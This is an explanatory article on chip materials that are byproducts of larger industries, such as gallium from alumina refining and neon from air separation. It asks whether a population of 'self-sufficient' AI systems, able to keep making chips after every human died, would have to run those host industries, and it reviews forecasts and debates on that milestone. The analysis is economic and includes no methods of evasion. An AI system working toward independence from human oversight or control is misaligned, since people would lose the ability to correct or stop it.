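# Chip materials that are byproducts of larger industries, and whether an economy without people would have to run those industries

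## How chip materials come to be byproducts

Computer chips consist mostly of silicon, which is abundant, but making them also requires metals for transistors and wiring, gases for lasers and vacuum chambers, and acids for cleaning. Integrated circuits used twelve chemical elements in 1980 and more than sixty by 2014, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Metals*, a study of the environmental burden of metal production published that year.

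Many chip materials have no dedicated mines or plants. Companies recover them from the ore, gas or waste of a larger industry that sells something else: gallium from alumina refining, germanium from zinc smelting, neon from the plants that separate air into oxygen and nitrogen, and helium from natural gas. Industrial ecologists, who study how materials flow through economies, have worried for years that the supply of the smaller material depends on the market for the larger one. This dependence also matters to AI forecasters who ask whether AI systems that went on making chips with no people left would have to run the alumina refineries and zinc smelters too.

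### Gallium in an alumina refinery

Bauxite is the ore of aluminium. A refinery dissolves it in hot caustic soda and precipitates alumina, the oxide that smelters turn into aluminium. Some of the gallium in the ore also dissolves, and it builds up as the refinery reuses the liquid. Almost every refinery outside China leaves the gallium there. To sell it, a refinery adds a recovery circuit, which is extra equipment that removes the gallium from the liquid.

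Alumina refining is gallium's host industry, meaning that sales of its main product, alumina, pay for the mine, the boilers and the digestion tanks. Sales of the byproduct, gallium, have to cover only the cost of the circuit that extracts it. Without alumina sales, they would have to cover the mine and the rest of the refinery too.

At present prices, a plant that processed bauxite for gallium alone would lose money. Gallium is chemically similar to aluminium, so it is scattered through aluminium's minerals and seldom forms deposits of its own. Bauxite contains an average of 50 grams of gallium per tonne, according to Schnebele's *Gallium* (2026), a two-page sheet in the US Geological Survey (USGS) report *Mineral Commodity Summaries 2026*. American importers paid about $580 a kilogram for gallium in 2025, so a tonne of bauxite yields about $29 worth even if the plant recovers all of it.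 The bauxite itself costs about $32 a tonne, based on import values in Merrill's *Bauxite and Alumina* (2026), and the plant would also have to buy caustic soda and fuel. The half tonne of alumina in the same ore is worth close to $300.

The totals for the whole industry are even more lopsided, because most of the gallium is never recovered. Producers worldwide made about 900 tonnes of gallium and about 150 million tonnes of alumina in 2025. At American import prices, the gallium was worth roughly $520 million and the alumina $88 billion, so gallium added about 0.6% to what alumina brought in. China produced 99% of the gallium, and its gallium was worth just under 1% as much as its alumina. These figures are rough, since prices inside China may well differ from American import values. If the price of gallium doubled, a Chinese refiner's revenue would rise by about 1%. A manager deciding how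 much bauxite to process will therefore look at alumina, whose American import price rose by a fifth between 2023 and 2024 alone.

A group of zinc mines in Tennessee produced ore containing germanium, which a smelter in Clarksville recovered as a concentrate for export. The mines stopped work in November 2023. The average price of germanium metal then rose from $1,392 a kilogram in 2023 to about $4,100 in 2025 (Tolcin, *Germanium*, 2026). A mine can stay closed for many reasons, but this threefold rise in the price of the byproduct was not enough to reopen these within two years. Crews did use the closure to drill for more zinc, germanium and gallium (Tolcin, *Zinc*, 2026), so the higher price may still have some effect.

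Thomas Graedel, an industrial ecologist at Yale, said of such metals in the World Economic Forum's *Do metals used in high-tech products face supply risks?* (2015), "You can't mine specifically for them." According to USGS's *Life Cycles of Byproduct Critical Minerals*, a new deposit means new supply for most minerals, but the supply of tellurium, indium, gallium and germanium depends on somebody recovering a different mineral. Graedel's "can't" is an economic limit on what miners will do at the prices they face, and much more may be chemically possible.

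### Companionality

Nassar, Graedel and Harper (2015), in *By-product metals are technologically essential but have problematic supply*, measured how much of the supply of 62 metals and metalloids (elements such as selenium that are only partly metallic) comes as a byproduct of other metals. They called this share companionality. For each element, they checked whether it was the main product at each of the world's sources of newly mined material, which usually meant the product that earned the most revenue. They counted output from any other source as companion production. The scale runs from 0, when the element is the main product at every source, to 100, when it is the main product at none.

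Of the 62 elements, 38 scored above 50. Ruthenium and iridium scored 100, while platinum, whose ores they come from, scored 16. Silver scored about 71. A few deposits are rich enough to mine for silver, but most of it is mined with zinc, lead, copper or gold. Gallium, germanium, indium, selenium, tellurium and hafnium are all in the companion group. At least 90% of selenium and tellurium is a byproduct of copper, and nearly all indium comes from zinc ores that contain a few parts per million of it. Germanium is also one of 18 companion metals that only a few countries produce and almost nobody recycles from discarded goods.

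Nassar and his co-authors describe these scores as informed estimates. Producers sell companion metals on private contracts and don't disclose their recovery rates, so the team had to derive the numbers from company reports, reference works and private consultation. Most of the data are for 2008, and scores can change over time. Molybdenum's ranged between 47 and 75 from 1985 to 2013, as the balance of production shifted between copper mines and mines worked for molybdenum itself.

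The same paper proposes a stricter test. A metal can earn less than its neighbour in the ore and still earn enough to keep the mine open by itself, and in that case it is hardly dependent. The stricter version asks what part of an operation's costs the metal's own revenue would fail to cover:

companionality of metal *i* = Σ over operations *j* of [100 × (1 − min(revenue of *i* at *j* ÷ cost of sales at *j*, 1)) × sales volume of *i* at *j*] ÷ total sales volume of *i*

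The cost of sales includes mining, concentrating, smelting, refining and depreciation. A metal scores 0 at an operation if its revenue could cover all of that cost, and 95 if it could cover a twentieth. The average gives more weight to operations that sell more of the metal. On the rough figures above, gallium would score about 99 at a Chinese refinery that just broke even.

Nassar and colleagues could find the accounts needed for the stricter measure only for the platinum group, at 36 operations. Under that measure, iridium's score fell from 100 to 99, ruthenium's from 100 to 95, and rhodium's from 100 to 48. Rhodium's price was so high in 2008 that it could nearly have supported some mines on its own. A metal's dependence under this measure therefore changes with its price, even when the ore stays the same. A high score shows that the mine relies on revenue from other metals at a given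 year's prices. It does not show whether a buyer with no interest in profit could get the material some other way, which varies by material.

Ruthenium shows how a score near 100 affects a metal's market. Late in 2006, hard disk makers wanted much more of it, and so did speculators. Mining companies could not produce more ruthenium without producing more platinum, so stocks left over from earlier years had to fill part of the gap. By February 2007 the price had reached $870 an ounce, nine times its level a year earlier. *Modeling interconnected minerals markets with multicommodity supply curves* reports from earlier research that byproduct metals generally have more volatile prices than their hosts.

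Mines, smelters and refineries discard most of their byproducts, so byproduct output can grow a lot without any growth in the host industry. This affects how much of a host industry a chipmaker needs. USGS puts recovery at less than 5% of the ore's content in the worst cases, and Nassar and colleagues found efficiencies as low as 10% for some metals. Between 1975 and 2012, primary production of indium rose by 1,675%, largely because of demand for flat-panel displays, while zinc production rose by only 231%. Indium production could grow faster because zinc producers had become better at recovering it.

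Companionality was designed for metals in ores, so it leaves out the gases and acids that chip factories use. *Alloy information helps prioritize material criticality lists* later extended the data to some of the missing elements, including helium. The same idea applies to neon and sulfuric acid, because sales of another product pay for the plants that produce them.

### What the materials do

A chip factory builds circuits layer by layer on wafers, which are silicon discs usually 300 mm across. Some of the materials below end up in the finished chip. The factory uses up others during production, and a few go into its tools or the equipment around the processor. The air separation units in the first rows are plants that liquefy air and distil it into oxygen, nitrogen, argon and, if they have the equipment, the rarer gases.

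| Material | Host industry | Job in or around chipmaking | What it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neon | Air separation | Most of the gas in the deep-ultraviolet lasers that print circuit patterns | Silicon chips |
| Krypton | Air separation | Active gas in some of those lasers; plasma etching | Silicon chips |
| Xenon | Air separation | Plasma etching | Silicon chips, chiefly memory |
| Helium | Natural gas | Cools wafers, carries other gases, reveals leaks in vacuum equipment | Silicon chips |
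| Sulfuric acid | Oil refining, gas processing, metal smelting | Strips and cleans wafers between steps | Silicon chips |
| Hafnium | Zirconium refining | Insulating oxide film between a transistor's gate and its channel | Silicon processors |
| Arsenic | Copper smelting | Trace additive that makes silicon conduct; half of gallium arsenide | Silicon chips, lasers, radio chips |
| Gallium | Alumina refining | Gallium nitride and gallium arsenide devices | Power electronics, lasers, radio chips |
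| Germanium | Zinc smelting, coal ash | Core of optical fibre; silicon-germanium in some transistors | Optical links, with a little in processors |
| Indium | Zinc smelting | Indium phosphide lasers and light detectors | Optical links |
| Selenium, tellurium | Copper refining | Thermoelectric coolers that hold lasers at a steady temperature; some memory cells | Optical links, specialised memory |
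| Ruthenium | Platinum mining | Protective layer on the mirrors of the most advanced lithography machines; hard disks | Chipmaking tools, data storage |
| Iridium | Platinum mining | Crucibles for growing oxide crystals | Laser optics, radio filters |

The most important byproduct materials for the silicon chips that run AI systems are hafnium, helium, neon and sulfuric acid. Only the hafnium stays in the chip, as a film a couple of nanometres thick, while the factory consumes the other three. Chips are a minor use of hafnium. Johnston's *Zirconium and Hafnium* (2026) lists superalloys, the heat-resistant metals in jet engines, as the leading use of hafnium metal. Semiconductors account for 32% of neon use, 67% of krypton use and 36% of xenon use in the United States, by the estimates in Goodin's *Helium and Rare Gases* (2026). Goodin gives no separate semiconductor figure for helium, but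 groups semiconductors with fibre optics and controlled atmospheres, which together account for 17% of use. Chip factories need helium mainly for cooling and leak detection, according to the Oregon Group, a site that writes for investors.

Most gallium and indium, and much of the germanium, goes into devices other than processors. Schnebele attributes 73% of American gallium consumption to integrated circuits, but these are gallium arsenide and gallium nitride circuits that amplify radio signals and convert power. Another 26% goes into lasers, light-emitting diodes and similar devices. Tolcin ranks fibre optics first among American uses of germanium and infrared optics second, with semiconductors and solar cells behind them. Advanced processors do contain a little germanium, because designers use silicon-germanium to strain the silicon in a transistor, which lets current flow faster.

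Gallium and indium may still belong on the list. A data centre needs power converters for its processors and, once it has thousands of processors, optical links between them. Silicon can do the power conversion with larger losses, and copper cable can carry data over short distances. Switching to another special material may help less. For example, indium phosphide can replace gallium arsenide in some infrared lasers, but this replaces a dependence on alumina refining with one on zinc smelting. Nassar and colleagues found that the best substitute for a companion metal is often another companion metal, sometimes from the same host.

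### Self-sufficient AI

At the start of 2026, the writer Ajeya Cotra proposed self-sufficient AI as a milestone for forecasters in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. She defines it as a population of AI systems with enough chips, power plants, factories and robots to keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human died at once. The machinery has to be in place and under the systems' control, so ability alone would not qualify them.

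Cotra's sketch of the work includes robots that mine high-purity quartz, turn it into wafers, etch the wafers with lithography machines and construct the buildings and power sources that the finished chips need. Quartz has its own mines, but hafnium and most of the materials in the table above do not. Robots that could do every step in her sketch would therefore still run short of materials that are now byproducts of the supply chains for aluminium, galvanised steel, heating gas and motor fuel. Which of these host industries would a self-sufficient AI have to operate, and would it need them at close to their present size?

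## Three answers to whether the host industries would have to run

Forecasters and bloggers have come close to three different answers, mostly while discussing robots or economic growth. The whole-host view is that making chips requires whole industries. Gallium production requires an alumina refinery, the refinery needs bauxite mines and caustic soda plants, and those have suppliers of their own, so nobody could make the industrial base small. On the small-source view, chips need so little of each material that a small dedicated plant could supply it, even if that plant would go bankrupt today. On the shared-host view, the large industries would run anyway because robots, power lines and buildings would need aluminium and steel, and extracting the gallium would take few extra resources.

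### The debate between Cotra and Lee

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 interview in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree by decades about when AI might become self-sufficient. Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, thinks it will more likely than not happen within ten years. She wrote in Planned Obsolescence that it might happen within five. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, thinks there is less than a 10% chance of it happening within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

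Much of the gap comes from their views of robots. Cotra suspects that humanoid robots do little useful work today mainly because their control software is poor, so better AI could make existing machines useful. Lee thinks robot hands are also far short of human ones, and that robots break too easily. A robot that goes back to the factory for repair every week isn't worth buying. He expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the abilities of a person to a hundred million or a billion cheap, repairable copies. He is cautious partly because of his own reporting. Six years before the interview, he wrote that sidewalk delivery robots seemed about to spread everywhere. The company that made them grew, but the robots are still not everywhere.

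Cotra guessed that today's AI systems depend on the work of tens of millions of people. Lee replied "Yeah", and neither gave a calculation. Lee had already used the same figure for a different case, a society where an AI makes all the decisions and people wearing cameras and earpieces carry them out. Cotra asked whether millions of robots could do most of that work with only thousands of people helping. Lee said no, though he didn't know whether the right number was millions or hundreds of millions.

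Cotra wants somebody to map the whole production chain and count the people in it. The result would depend heavily on where the chain ends. If an AI's gallium supply chain includes only the recovery circuits, the count covers just the few people who operate them, but adding the refineries and bauxite mines makes it much higher. The same choice comes up for zinc smelters and gas fields.

### The case that whole industries come along

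Clara Collier raised this problem when she interviewed Cotra. She said that AI's supply chain includes mining ores and organising transport as well as chipmaking, though these are easy to overlook. She found it very hard to separate the chips and energy that support AI from the rest of the economy. Companies also have less reason to automate an obscure upstream supplier than a chip factory.

Lee argues that even if robots could do 99% of the work of mining, logging or replacing cables, a person would still have to be at each site for the other 1%. If a resource comes from a mine in Chile, for example, someone has to be at that mine. The sites are far apart, so a small group living in one place could not cover them all.

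Lee counts jobs and does not mention byproducts. His argument applies to byproducts only if chipmakers cannot get them without the host industries. If that is true of germanium, someone also has to be at a zinc mine and a zinc smelter, even though processors contain only traces of germanium.

Part of Lee's argument is about cost. He expects companies to keep people for the awkward tasks because a robot bolted to the floor, with a human helper, is cheaper than a humanoid. That is a good reason to expect people in these plants as long as companies can hire them, but it is weaker evidence about what robots could do without people.

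Another argument for the whole-host view comes from critics of anithite, an engineer on the forum LessWrong who thinks a small part of the economy could split off and grow alone. The critics argue that almost every product is within about three steps of steel, concrete or copper wire. Products that contain none of these depend on others that do, usually in several ways. A separate economy would therefore have to make nearly all the staple goods itself, at prices close to those outside. By this reasoning, it would be about as large as a big country's economy, although it could do without fine cheese, wine and art.

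We can learn from these connections which industries the separate economy would contain, but much less about how large each would be. If a chip factory needs a thousand tonnes of steel for its frame, the economy only has to make that much steel for it. Byproducts are harder to scale down this way because they are produced in proportion to the host industry's main product.

Bauxite contains an average of 50 grams of gallium per tonne, so producing one kilogram of gallium takes at least 20 tonnes of ore. This is gallium's host ratio, the amount of host material a plant must process to recover one unit of the byproduct. The same 20 tonnes contain about 10 tonnes of alumina. An economy with no use for the alumina could discard it, but it would still have to mine and dissolve the ore.

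dnhkng, in *The Silicon Leash*, a blog post about why a superintelligent AI would need people, comes nearer to chip materials. The post gives AI at least 10 to 20 years of dependence on the human-run chip supply chain. One reason is that specialist suppliers have many customers besides chipmakers. The companies that make photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on which a factory prints circuit patterns, also serve makers of cars and medical devices. If those markets collapsed, dnhkng expects the suppliers to close the product line, because it would fall below the smallest scale at which it is viable.

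An alumina refinery that lost its aluminium customers would face the same problem, since gallium sales could never cover its costs. But AI systems that controlled the refinery and wanted the gallium could run it at a loss, because they wouldn't need revenue as a company does. Their decision would depend on how small a working refinery can be, and how much energy and equipment it would take from other uses.

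### The case for small dedicated sources

Anithite describes the economy as a graph, a network that links each industry to its suppliers. Part of the network can grow by itself if it does not need increasing supplies from the parts that are not growing. Anithite has in mind a stripped-down core that makes machine tools, wire, sheet metal, electric motors and many other kinds of equipment. This core would be very large, but anithite expects it to be much smaller than all of today's manufacturing, most of which serves consumers.

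Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* had earlier described a hypothetical loop of two companies. One makes mining robots and buys steel from the other, which buys its robots, and the two keep trading and growing whether or not anyone else wants either product. *Ascended Economy?* leaves open whether anything as complicated as a real economy could form such a loop.

Anithite's core would buy its semiconductors and rare earths from the wider economy, and anithite says that chip production could wait. That order makes sense for automating an economy full of people, but a self-sufficient AI would have nobody to buy from. Showing that a small core can make motors and machine tools therefore does not settle whether a small core can make processors.

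The same difficulty arises with a much smaller design. In *It's Time for a Self-Reproducing Machine*, the engineer Feynman describes a metal shed, one metre on each side, full of robot arms and machine tools. Someone would feed it a 60-kilogram package of steel castings, electronics and other parts, and about a month later it would have built a copy of itself. Feynman thinks he could make the machine tools 98% steel and lubricant by weight. Engineers call the parts such a machine cannot make for itself "vitamins", and in this design they include the chips. Several readers replied that the electronics were the hard part.

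Feynman chose to import these parts because, in his words, "The smallest technological system capable of physical self-reproduction is the entire economy." One reader pointed out that this can't be strictly true, since an economy without pianos, piano makers or piano teachers could still reproduce itself. The disagreement is then about what else an economy could drop. The vitamins' low weight doesn't settle that question, because making a few grams of a material can still require a large plant.

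Anithite gets closer to byproducts when discussing embargoes. Russia's invasion of Ukraine disrupted large air separation plants at Ukrainian steelworks, and neon production fell. *The Silicon Leash* cites Ukraine's former share of semiconductor neon, roughly half, as evidence that the supply chain is fragile. Anithite concludes the opposite, because chipmakers recycled neon and found other suppliers, and "nothing really happened". Anithite expects the same with rare earths, since chipmakers use little of them and can outbid everyone else.

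The neon episode is good evidence that chipmakers can cope with losing one group of suppliers, but weak evidence that they could cope if the host industries stopped. Chipmakers can outbid other customers for a material only while someone is still producing it. Recycling helps more, but it can't supply a growing industry by itself.

A better example of a small dedicated source is anithite's answer to a quartz embargo. Chipmakers grow silicon crystals in crucibles of very pure quartz. The industry already purifies silicon compounds to make wafers, and anithite suggests turning a little of that supply into silica for the crucibles. In the same answer, anithite roughly estimates that the crucibles would need less than about 5% as much material as the wafers. If so, the chip industry could replace a special mineral with a small addition to a process it already runs. Quartz is not a byproduct,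 though, and anithite does not offer a similar analysis for gallium, germanium or hafnium.

Researchers who design self-replicating machines try from the start to use fewer materials. Ellery, for example, aims for the fewest materials and chemical processes that would let a machine copy itself, with a single electrochemical process to extract all the metals. A chipmaker could likewise design chips that need fewer byproducts. How many it could eliminate depends on what each material does. Hafnium in a transistor, for instance, may be harder to give up than gallium in a power converter.

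### The case that the hosts would run anyway

Cotra's answer to Collier's question was general-purpose robots. She compared physical work to mental work, where engineers first wrote special programs for arithmetic and chess. Later, models trained on a very broad range of material became able to code, converse and write essays at around the same time. She expects mining, power construction and maintenance to follow this pattern, with robots that can also handle tasks nobody prepared them for. An obscure supplier would then not need its own automation project. She wrote in Planned Obsolescence that if other firms in the supply chain were slow to automate, AI companies could try to take over more of it themselves.

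This is an argument about labour. If general-purpose robots can run an alumina refinery as well as a chip factory, AI systems can have both, but they might not want both. The shared-host view also requires that an AI economy would use a lot of aluminium, zinc and whatever else the hosts sell.

Davidson and Hadshar (2025) make part of that claim in *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a rough research note. They work at Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. They describe three stages of industrial growth: AI first directs human workers, then robots replace the workers, and eventually very small machines do the building. They think it unlikely that any single robot could copy itself in the second stage. Instead, a whole set of factories would copy itself, with each factory producing parts for machines that make parts for other machines.

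To estimate how fast this could go, they compare the value of American manufacturers' physical capital with the value those manufacturers add each year. On these figures, the capital would take about two years to reproduce itself. They shorten this to a year or less, mainly because factories without people could run day and night and AI could manage them better. An economy that doubled every year would need huge amounts of metal, so it would probably run aluminium smelters even if it didn't need gallium.

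Davidson and Hadshar doubt that resource shortages would stop the growth. They argue that efficiency, substitutes and better mining have always overcome such shortages, and that a capable machine can consist mostly of common elements like carbon and oxygen, as the human body does. They call this a guess and ask for more research. Their argument is also mainly about total growth, which can be fast even while one byproduct runs short. They end with the caveat that some type of physical capital might improve more slowly than robots and hold everything else back.

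They also say the machines would have to be able to make every machine in the modern economy, but this requirement is for growth that people would value. An AI economy without people could stop making passenger cars and kitchen appliances, and perhaps then do without some host industries.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, has worked out the growth in more detail. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* uses input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other, and finds that a fully automated economy could double about once a year with current technology. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* adds that today's economy makes too many consumer goods, and too little machinery and raw metal, for the fastest possible growth. If AI systems wanted to grow at full speed, metal production would be a larger share of the economy than it is now. This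 is the strongest support for the shared-host view, though Binder was not writing about byproducts either.

This support may not extend to every host industry. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* sketches a solar power system that AI could build quickly, with storage and 1,000-kilometre transmission lines. The system would take about ten days to generate the energy used to produce its materials. Aluminium smelting accounts for almost three of those days, more than any other process the paper lists. For 18 terawatts, roughly what the world uses now, the design needs 495 million tonnes of iron but only 380,000 tonnes of zinc. These figures leave out robots and buildings, which might use more zinc. On this evidence, the shared-host view is more convincing for gallium than for germanium.

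### Four questions that divide the views

1. **Can chipmakers get the material without its host?** A known process that works without the host would favour the small-source view, even if it is far too expensive for any company today. The whole-host view needs materials for which there is no such process, or only a hopeless one. A reader of Binder's series gave a possible example of the latter, in a quick calculation that extracting today's output of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy.

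2. **How much of the host's output do chips need?** This depends on the host ratio, on how much of the byproduct a plant can recover and on how much each chip uses. If a year's chips need the germanium from one small smelter, zinc smelting could shrink enormously and the small-source view would be nearly right without any new process. If they need the germanium from most of the world's smelters, the whole-host view would be right for that material.

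3. **Would the host be running anyway?** Evidence about what robots, power systems and factories consist of bears most directly on the shared-host view. Heavy use of aluminium would support it for gallium. An economy that ran on electricity might have little use for motor fuel, and then oil refineries would be a poor example of a shared host for sulfuric acid.

4. **Can the plants run without people?** If every mine and smelter needs someone on site, as Lee expects, a long list of hosts makes self-sufficient AI much harder to reach, and it does not help that the hosts have other customers. If robots can run almost any plant, as Cotra expects, AI systems could operate even an unwanted zinc industry, and the cost would be in energy and equipment.

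## Neon, krypton and xenon: air separation without steelmaking

Neon, krypton and xenon come from air, which is available everywhere, but until 2022 much of the neon for chipmaking came from air separation units that steelworks ran to get oxygen. A chip industry without steelworks would need another source. Chip factories use so much nitrogen that most modern ones already have an air separation unit next door.

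### How an air separation unit works

The unit separates gases by boiling point. Nitrogen boils at −196°C, argon at −186°C and oxygen at −183°C. Pilgrim and Stockman, who work for the gas company Linde, describe its usual sequence in *Invisible materials*. Adsorbers first remove moisture and carbon dioxide, which would otherwise freeze and block the flow. The plant then compresses and expands the air until it is cold enough to liquefy, and distils it in tall columns inside an insulated tower.

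Large plants generally use two columns, one at five or six times atmospheric pressure and one only slightly above atmospheric. In the higher-pressure column, nitrogen rises as vapour and an oxygen-rich liquid runs to the bottom. This liquid passes to the lower-pressure column, where it separates into nitrogen at the top and nearly pure oxygen at the bottom. A heat exchanger connects the two columns. The pressurised nitrogen condenses at a temperature slightly above the boiling point of the oxygen in the other column, so it can liquefy by giving its heat to the oxygen.

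Neon boils at −246°C, so the heat exchanger is far too warm to condense it. It gathers at the top of the higher-pressure column with helium and hydrogen, while the nitrogen around it condenses and drains away. Operators have to bleed this gas off because it slows heat transfer, and most plants release it.

To recover neon, a plant has to concentrate gas that it would otherwise release. *Cryogenic Rectification System for Neon Production*, a patent, describes condensing nitrogen out of the vapour from the top of the higher-pressure column. *System and Method for Recovery of Neon and Helium* (2019), a patent application, adds a small stripping column and condensers, and claims to recover over 95% of the neon in a crude gas that is more than half neon. Much of the liquid nitrogen returns to the main plant, so output of the other products hardly changes. These are design figures, and a working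 plant might do worse.

Krypton boils at −153°C and xenon at −108°C, so both stay liquid when oxygen boils and build up in the liquid oxygen at the bottom of the lower-pressure column. According to Air Liquide's *Krypton / Xenon*, a page from another large gas company, the recovery equipment takes a stream of this liquid and removes nitrous oxide and hydrocarbons. Hydrocarbons can explode in concentrated oxygen. More distillation produces a crude mixture of about 91% krypton, 7% xenon and 2% oxygen, with krypton and xenon still in roughly the same 13 to 1 ratio as in air. The plant compresses the mixture into cylinders and sends it elsewhere for final separation.

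Crude neon also needs a purifier. Catalysts and cold adsorbents can remove hydrogen and nitrogen, but helium is harder to separate because it is as inert as neon. Arkharov, Arkharov and colleagues, in *The designing of new process of high purity neon production*, cooled the mixture to about 10 degrees above absolute zero, where neon freezes onto a cold surface and helium remains a gas. Their neon was at least 99.999% pure, and their pilot unit could make one cubic metre an hour. A gas company then blends the pure neon with small amounts of other gases for the lasers. The blend is about 98% neon, according to Semiconductor Digest.

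### How much air it takes

Neon makes up about 18 parts per million of air by volume. A plant must therefore process 1,000,000 ÷ 18, or about 56,000, cubic metres of air for each cubic metre of neon, before any losses. Krypton and xenon are much scarcer:

| Gas | Parts per million of air | Air per cubic metre of gas | Air per kilogram of gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neon | 18 | 56,000 m³ | 80 tonnes |
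| Krypton | 1.1 | 910,000 m³ | 310 tonnes |
| Xenon | 0.086 | 11.6 million m³ | 2,600 tonnes |

A kilogram of neon takes four times as much air as a kilogram of gallium takes bauxite, but this overstates the difficulty of producing neon, because air doesn't have to be mined and the unused gases can be released back into the atmosphere. For neon, krypton and xenon, a high host ratio means more compressors, columns and electricity.

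### Why the neon came from steelworks

Steelmakers blow oxygen into molten iron to burn off carbon, and a big steelworks uses so much that it needs its own air separation units. Units of that size collect enough neon to cover the cost of recovering it, which small units seldom do. The Soviet Union built many big steelworks and fitted some of their air separation units with equipment to recover rare gases. After the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had two companies that could purify crude neon to the standard lasers require, Ingas in Mariupol and Cryoin in Odesa.

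Accounts differ on where the crude gas came from. Interfax-Ukraine's *Expert analysis*, a promotional article featuring Cryoin Engineering, lists Ukrainian steelworks in Mariupol, Kamianske and Zaporizhzhia. The subheading of Alper's March 2022 Reuters report, *Ukraine halts half of world's neon output for chips, clouding outlook*, called the neon a byproduct of Russian steelmaking. According to USITC, the American trade commission, trouble at the Russia-Ukraine border had worsened an earlier shortage, which suggests that at least some crude gas crossed that border. In that case, part of the chip industry's loss in 2022 was access to two purifiers, while some of the air separation units that supplied them were still running in Russia.

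### The 2022 shortage

Both companies had stopped production by 11 March 2022. Together they had supplied 45 to 54% of the world's semiconductor-grade neon, according to a Reuters calculation republished by CNN (2022). The research firm Techcet estimated that chipmakers used about 540 tonnes in 2021, so the shutdowns removed roughly 240 to 290 tonnes a year. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Crisis in Ukraine Spells More Trouble for Semiconductor Supply* gives higher shares, about 70% of world supply and historically as much as 90% of what American chipmakers needed. The Reuters range is probably more reliable for 2022 because it is based on the two companies' own figures. Ukraine was also a major supplier of krypton and xenon.

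Chipmakers could not have made up the shortfall just by outbidding other customers. SFA Oxford, a consultancy, estimates that lithography accounts for about 70% of world neon use. If so, all other customers together used about 230 tonnes a year, slightly less than the lost supply, and much of what they used may not have been pure enough for lasers.

An earlier shortage, in the mid-2010s, gives some idea of how expensive neon can become. A case study in Photonics Online reported savings of over 70 million litres of neon a year, worth more than $200 million, from new operating methods at Cymer, a maker of lithography lasers. That implies a price of about $3 a litre, but Cymer was promoting its own work, so it had a reason to choose a high price.

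The same operating methods helped again after 2022. SPIE, a society for optics and photonics, reported that laser makers had cut neon consumption by 25 to 70% by adjusting software and processes. Savings this large were possible because lasers do not destroy neon. Operators replace all the gas because the fluorine in it reacts with the inside of the laser and contaminants build up. The spent gas is still more than 95% neon, a far richer source than air.

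Neon recycling came later. EFC Gases & Advanced Materials (2023) announced in December that Cymer had approved its recycling system for Cymer lasers. In 2024, Samsung and SK Hynix became the first big memory makers to recycle neon, according to Tom's Hardware's *Gigaphoton debuts neon recycling system with claimed 50% recovery rate*. Gigaphoton, a Japanese laser maker, claims to recover 50% of the neon from its argon fluoride lasers, the type that prints the finest patterns in deep-ultraviolet lithography. Kanken Techno, another Japanese company, had demonstrated over 90% recovery but was still waiting for the laser makers' certification.

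New producers also appeared. Tom's Hardware, drawing on SFA Oxford, reports that South Korea increased production and started a national recycling programme. Taiwan added purifiers to air separation units at blast furnaces and aimed to supply itself within a few years. China added neon purification at both steelworks and petrochemical plants. American companies are developing air separation units at petrochemical sites on the Gulf coast, but these should not add much neon until near the end of the decade. The article gives no tonnages, so it is hard to tell how much of Ukraine's old share each country has replaced, or how much of the gap disappeared because lasers used less neon.

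Much of the replacement neon therefore still comes from steelworks. The petrochemical plants are better evidence that neon production does not require steelmaking, because they need oxygen for a different purpose and neon collects in their air separation columns in the same way. Steelworks create demand for oxygen, but no step in steelmaking involves neon.

An air separation unit contains steel, aluminium and copper. The steel goes in once, and the amount depends on the size of the plant. A defender of the whole-host view could object that building the unit still requires a steel industry, but the steel needed does not rise with every kilogram of neon, as oxygen sales to a steelworks do now.

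### A chip factory's own nitrogen plant

Chip factories themselves use large amounts of nitrogen from air separation. They use it to keep oxygen, moisture and particles away from wafers, and to purge vacuum pumps even when the tools are idle. Pilgrim and Stockman say that almost all factories working with 300 mm wafers use enough nitrogen to need production on site. Builders start purging the pipes with nitrogen before they install the first tools. A self-sufficient AI that made chips in roughly the present way would have to run air separation plants even if it used no steel.

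Could such a plant also supply the factory's neon? Festo, which sells equipment for saving nitrogen, says large chip factories use up to 50,000 cubic metres of nitrogen an hour. That is plausible, since Linde offers nitrogen generators of 6,000 to 50,000 cubic metres an hour (*On-Site Generation of Electronics Gases*) and Air Liquide offers them up to 65,000 (*Electronics Carrier Gas Yard*, 2026). Pilgrim and Stockman compare the daily nitrogen supply of a factory making 3D NAND, a type of flash memory, to the weight of 500 elephants. A supply of 50,000 cubic metres an hour is 1,500 tonnes a day, or three tonnes per elephant.

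Nitrogen is 78% of air, which sets a minimum for the air the plant takes in:

50,000 ÷ 0.78 ≈ 64,000 cubic metres of air an hour

64,000 × 18 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 1.15 cubic metres of neon an hour

1.15 × 8,760 hours ≈ 10,100 cubic metres of neon a year

At the 95% recovery in the patent application, the plant would yield about 9,600 cubic metres of neon, or 8.6 tonnes. The hourly flow is close to the capacity of the pilot purifier that Arkharov and colleagues built. Real plants take in more air than the minimum because some nitrogen leaves with the waste gas, so slightly more neon might be available.

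A factory's neon purchases are harder to estimate. Tom's Hardware reports that one Gigaphoton recycling unit saves up to 470 cubic metres a year at 50% recovery, so the lasers connected to it must use about 940. Each unit could serve up to five krypton fluoride lasers when Gigaphoton (2016) began field tests of the system. If a unit also serves five argon fluoride lasers, each laser uses about 190 cubic metres a year. The nitrogen plant could then supply about 50 lasers without recycling, 100 with 50% recycling and 500 with 90%.

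The weakest assumption is the number of lasers per unit. If each unit serves only one argon fluoride laser, the nitrogen plant could supply just ten lasers without recycling. But at that rate, the 540 tonnes of neon that chipmakers used in 2021 would have run only about 640 lasers worldwide, which seems too few because a single large factory can have dozens. On the more likely figure, a factory's own nitrogen plant could supply about as much neon as the factory needs, or several times as much as it needs with good recycling.

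About 63 nitrogen plants of this size could have supplied all the neon that chipmakers worldwide used in 2021. Air Liquide alone has delivered more than 100 nitrogen units of various sizes to electronics customers since 2011. It is building three plants in Taiwan and four in Japan, which together will supply up to 3.5 billion cubic metres of nitrogen, oxygen and argon a year to four chipmakers. The air entering those seven plants will contain at least 57 tonnes of neon a year, over a tenth of what chipmakers worldwide used in 2021.

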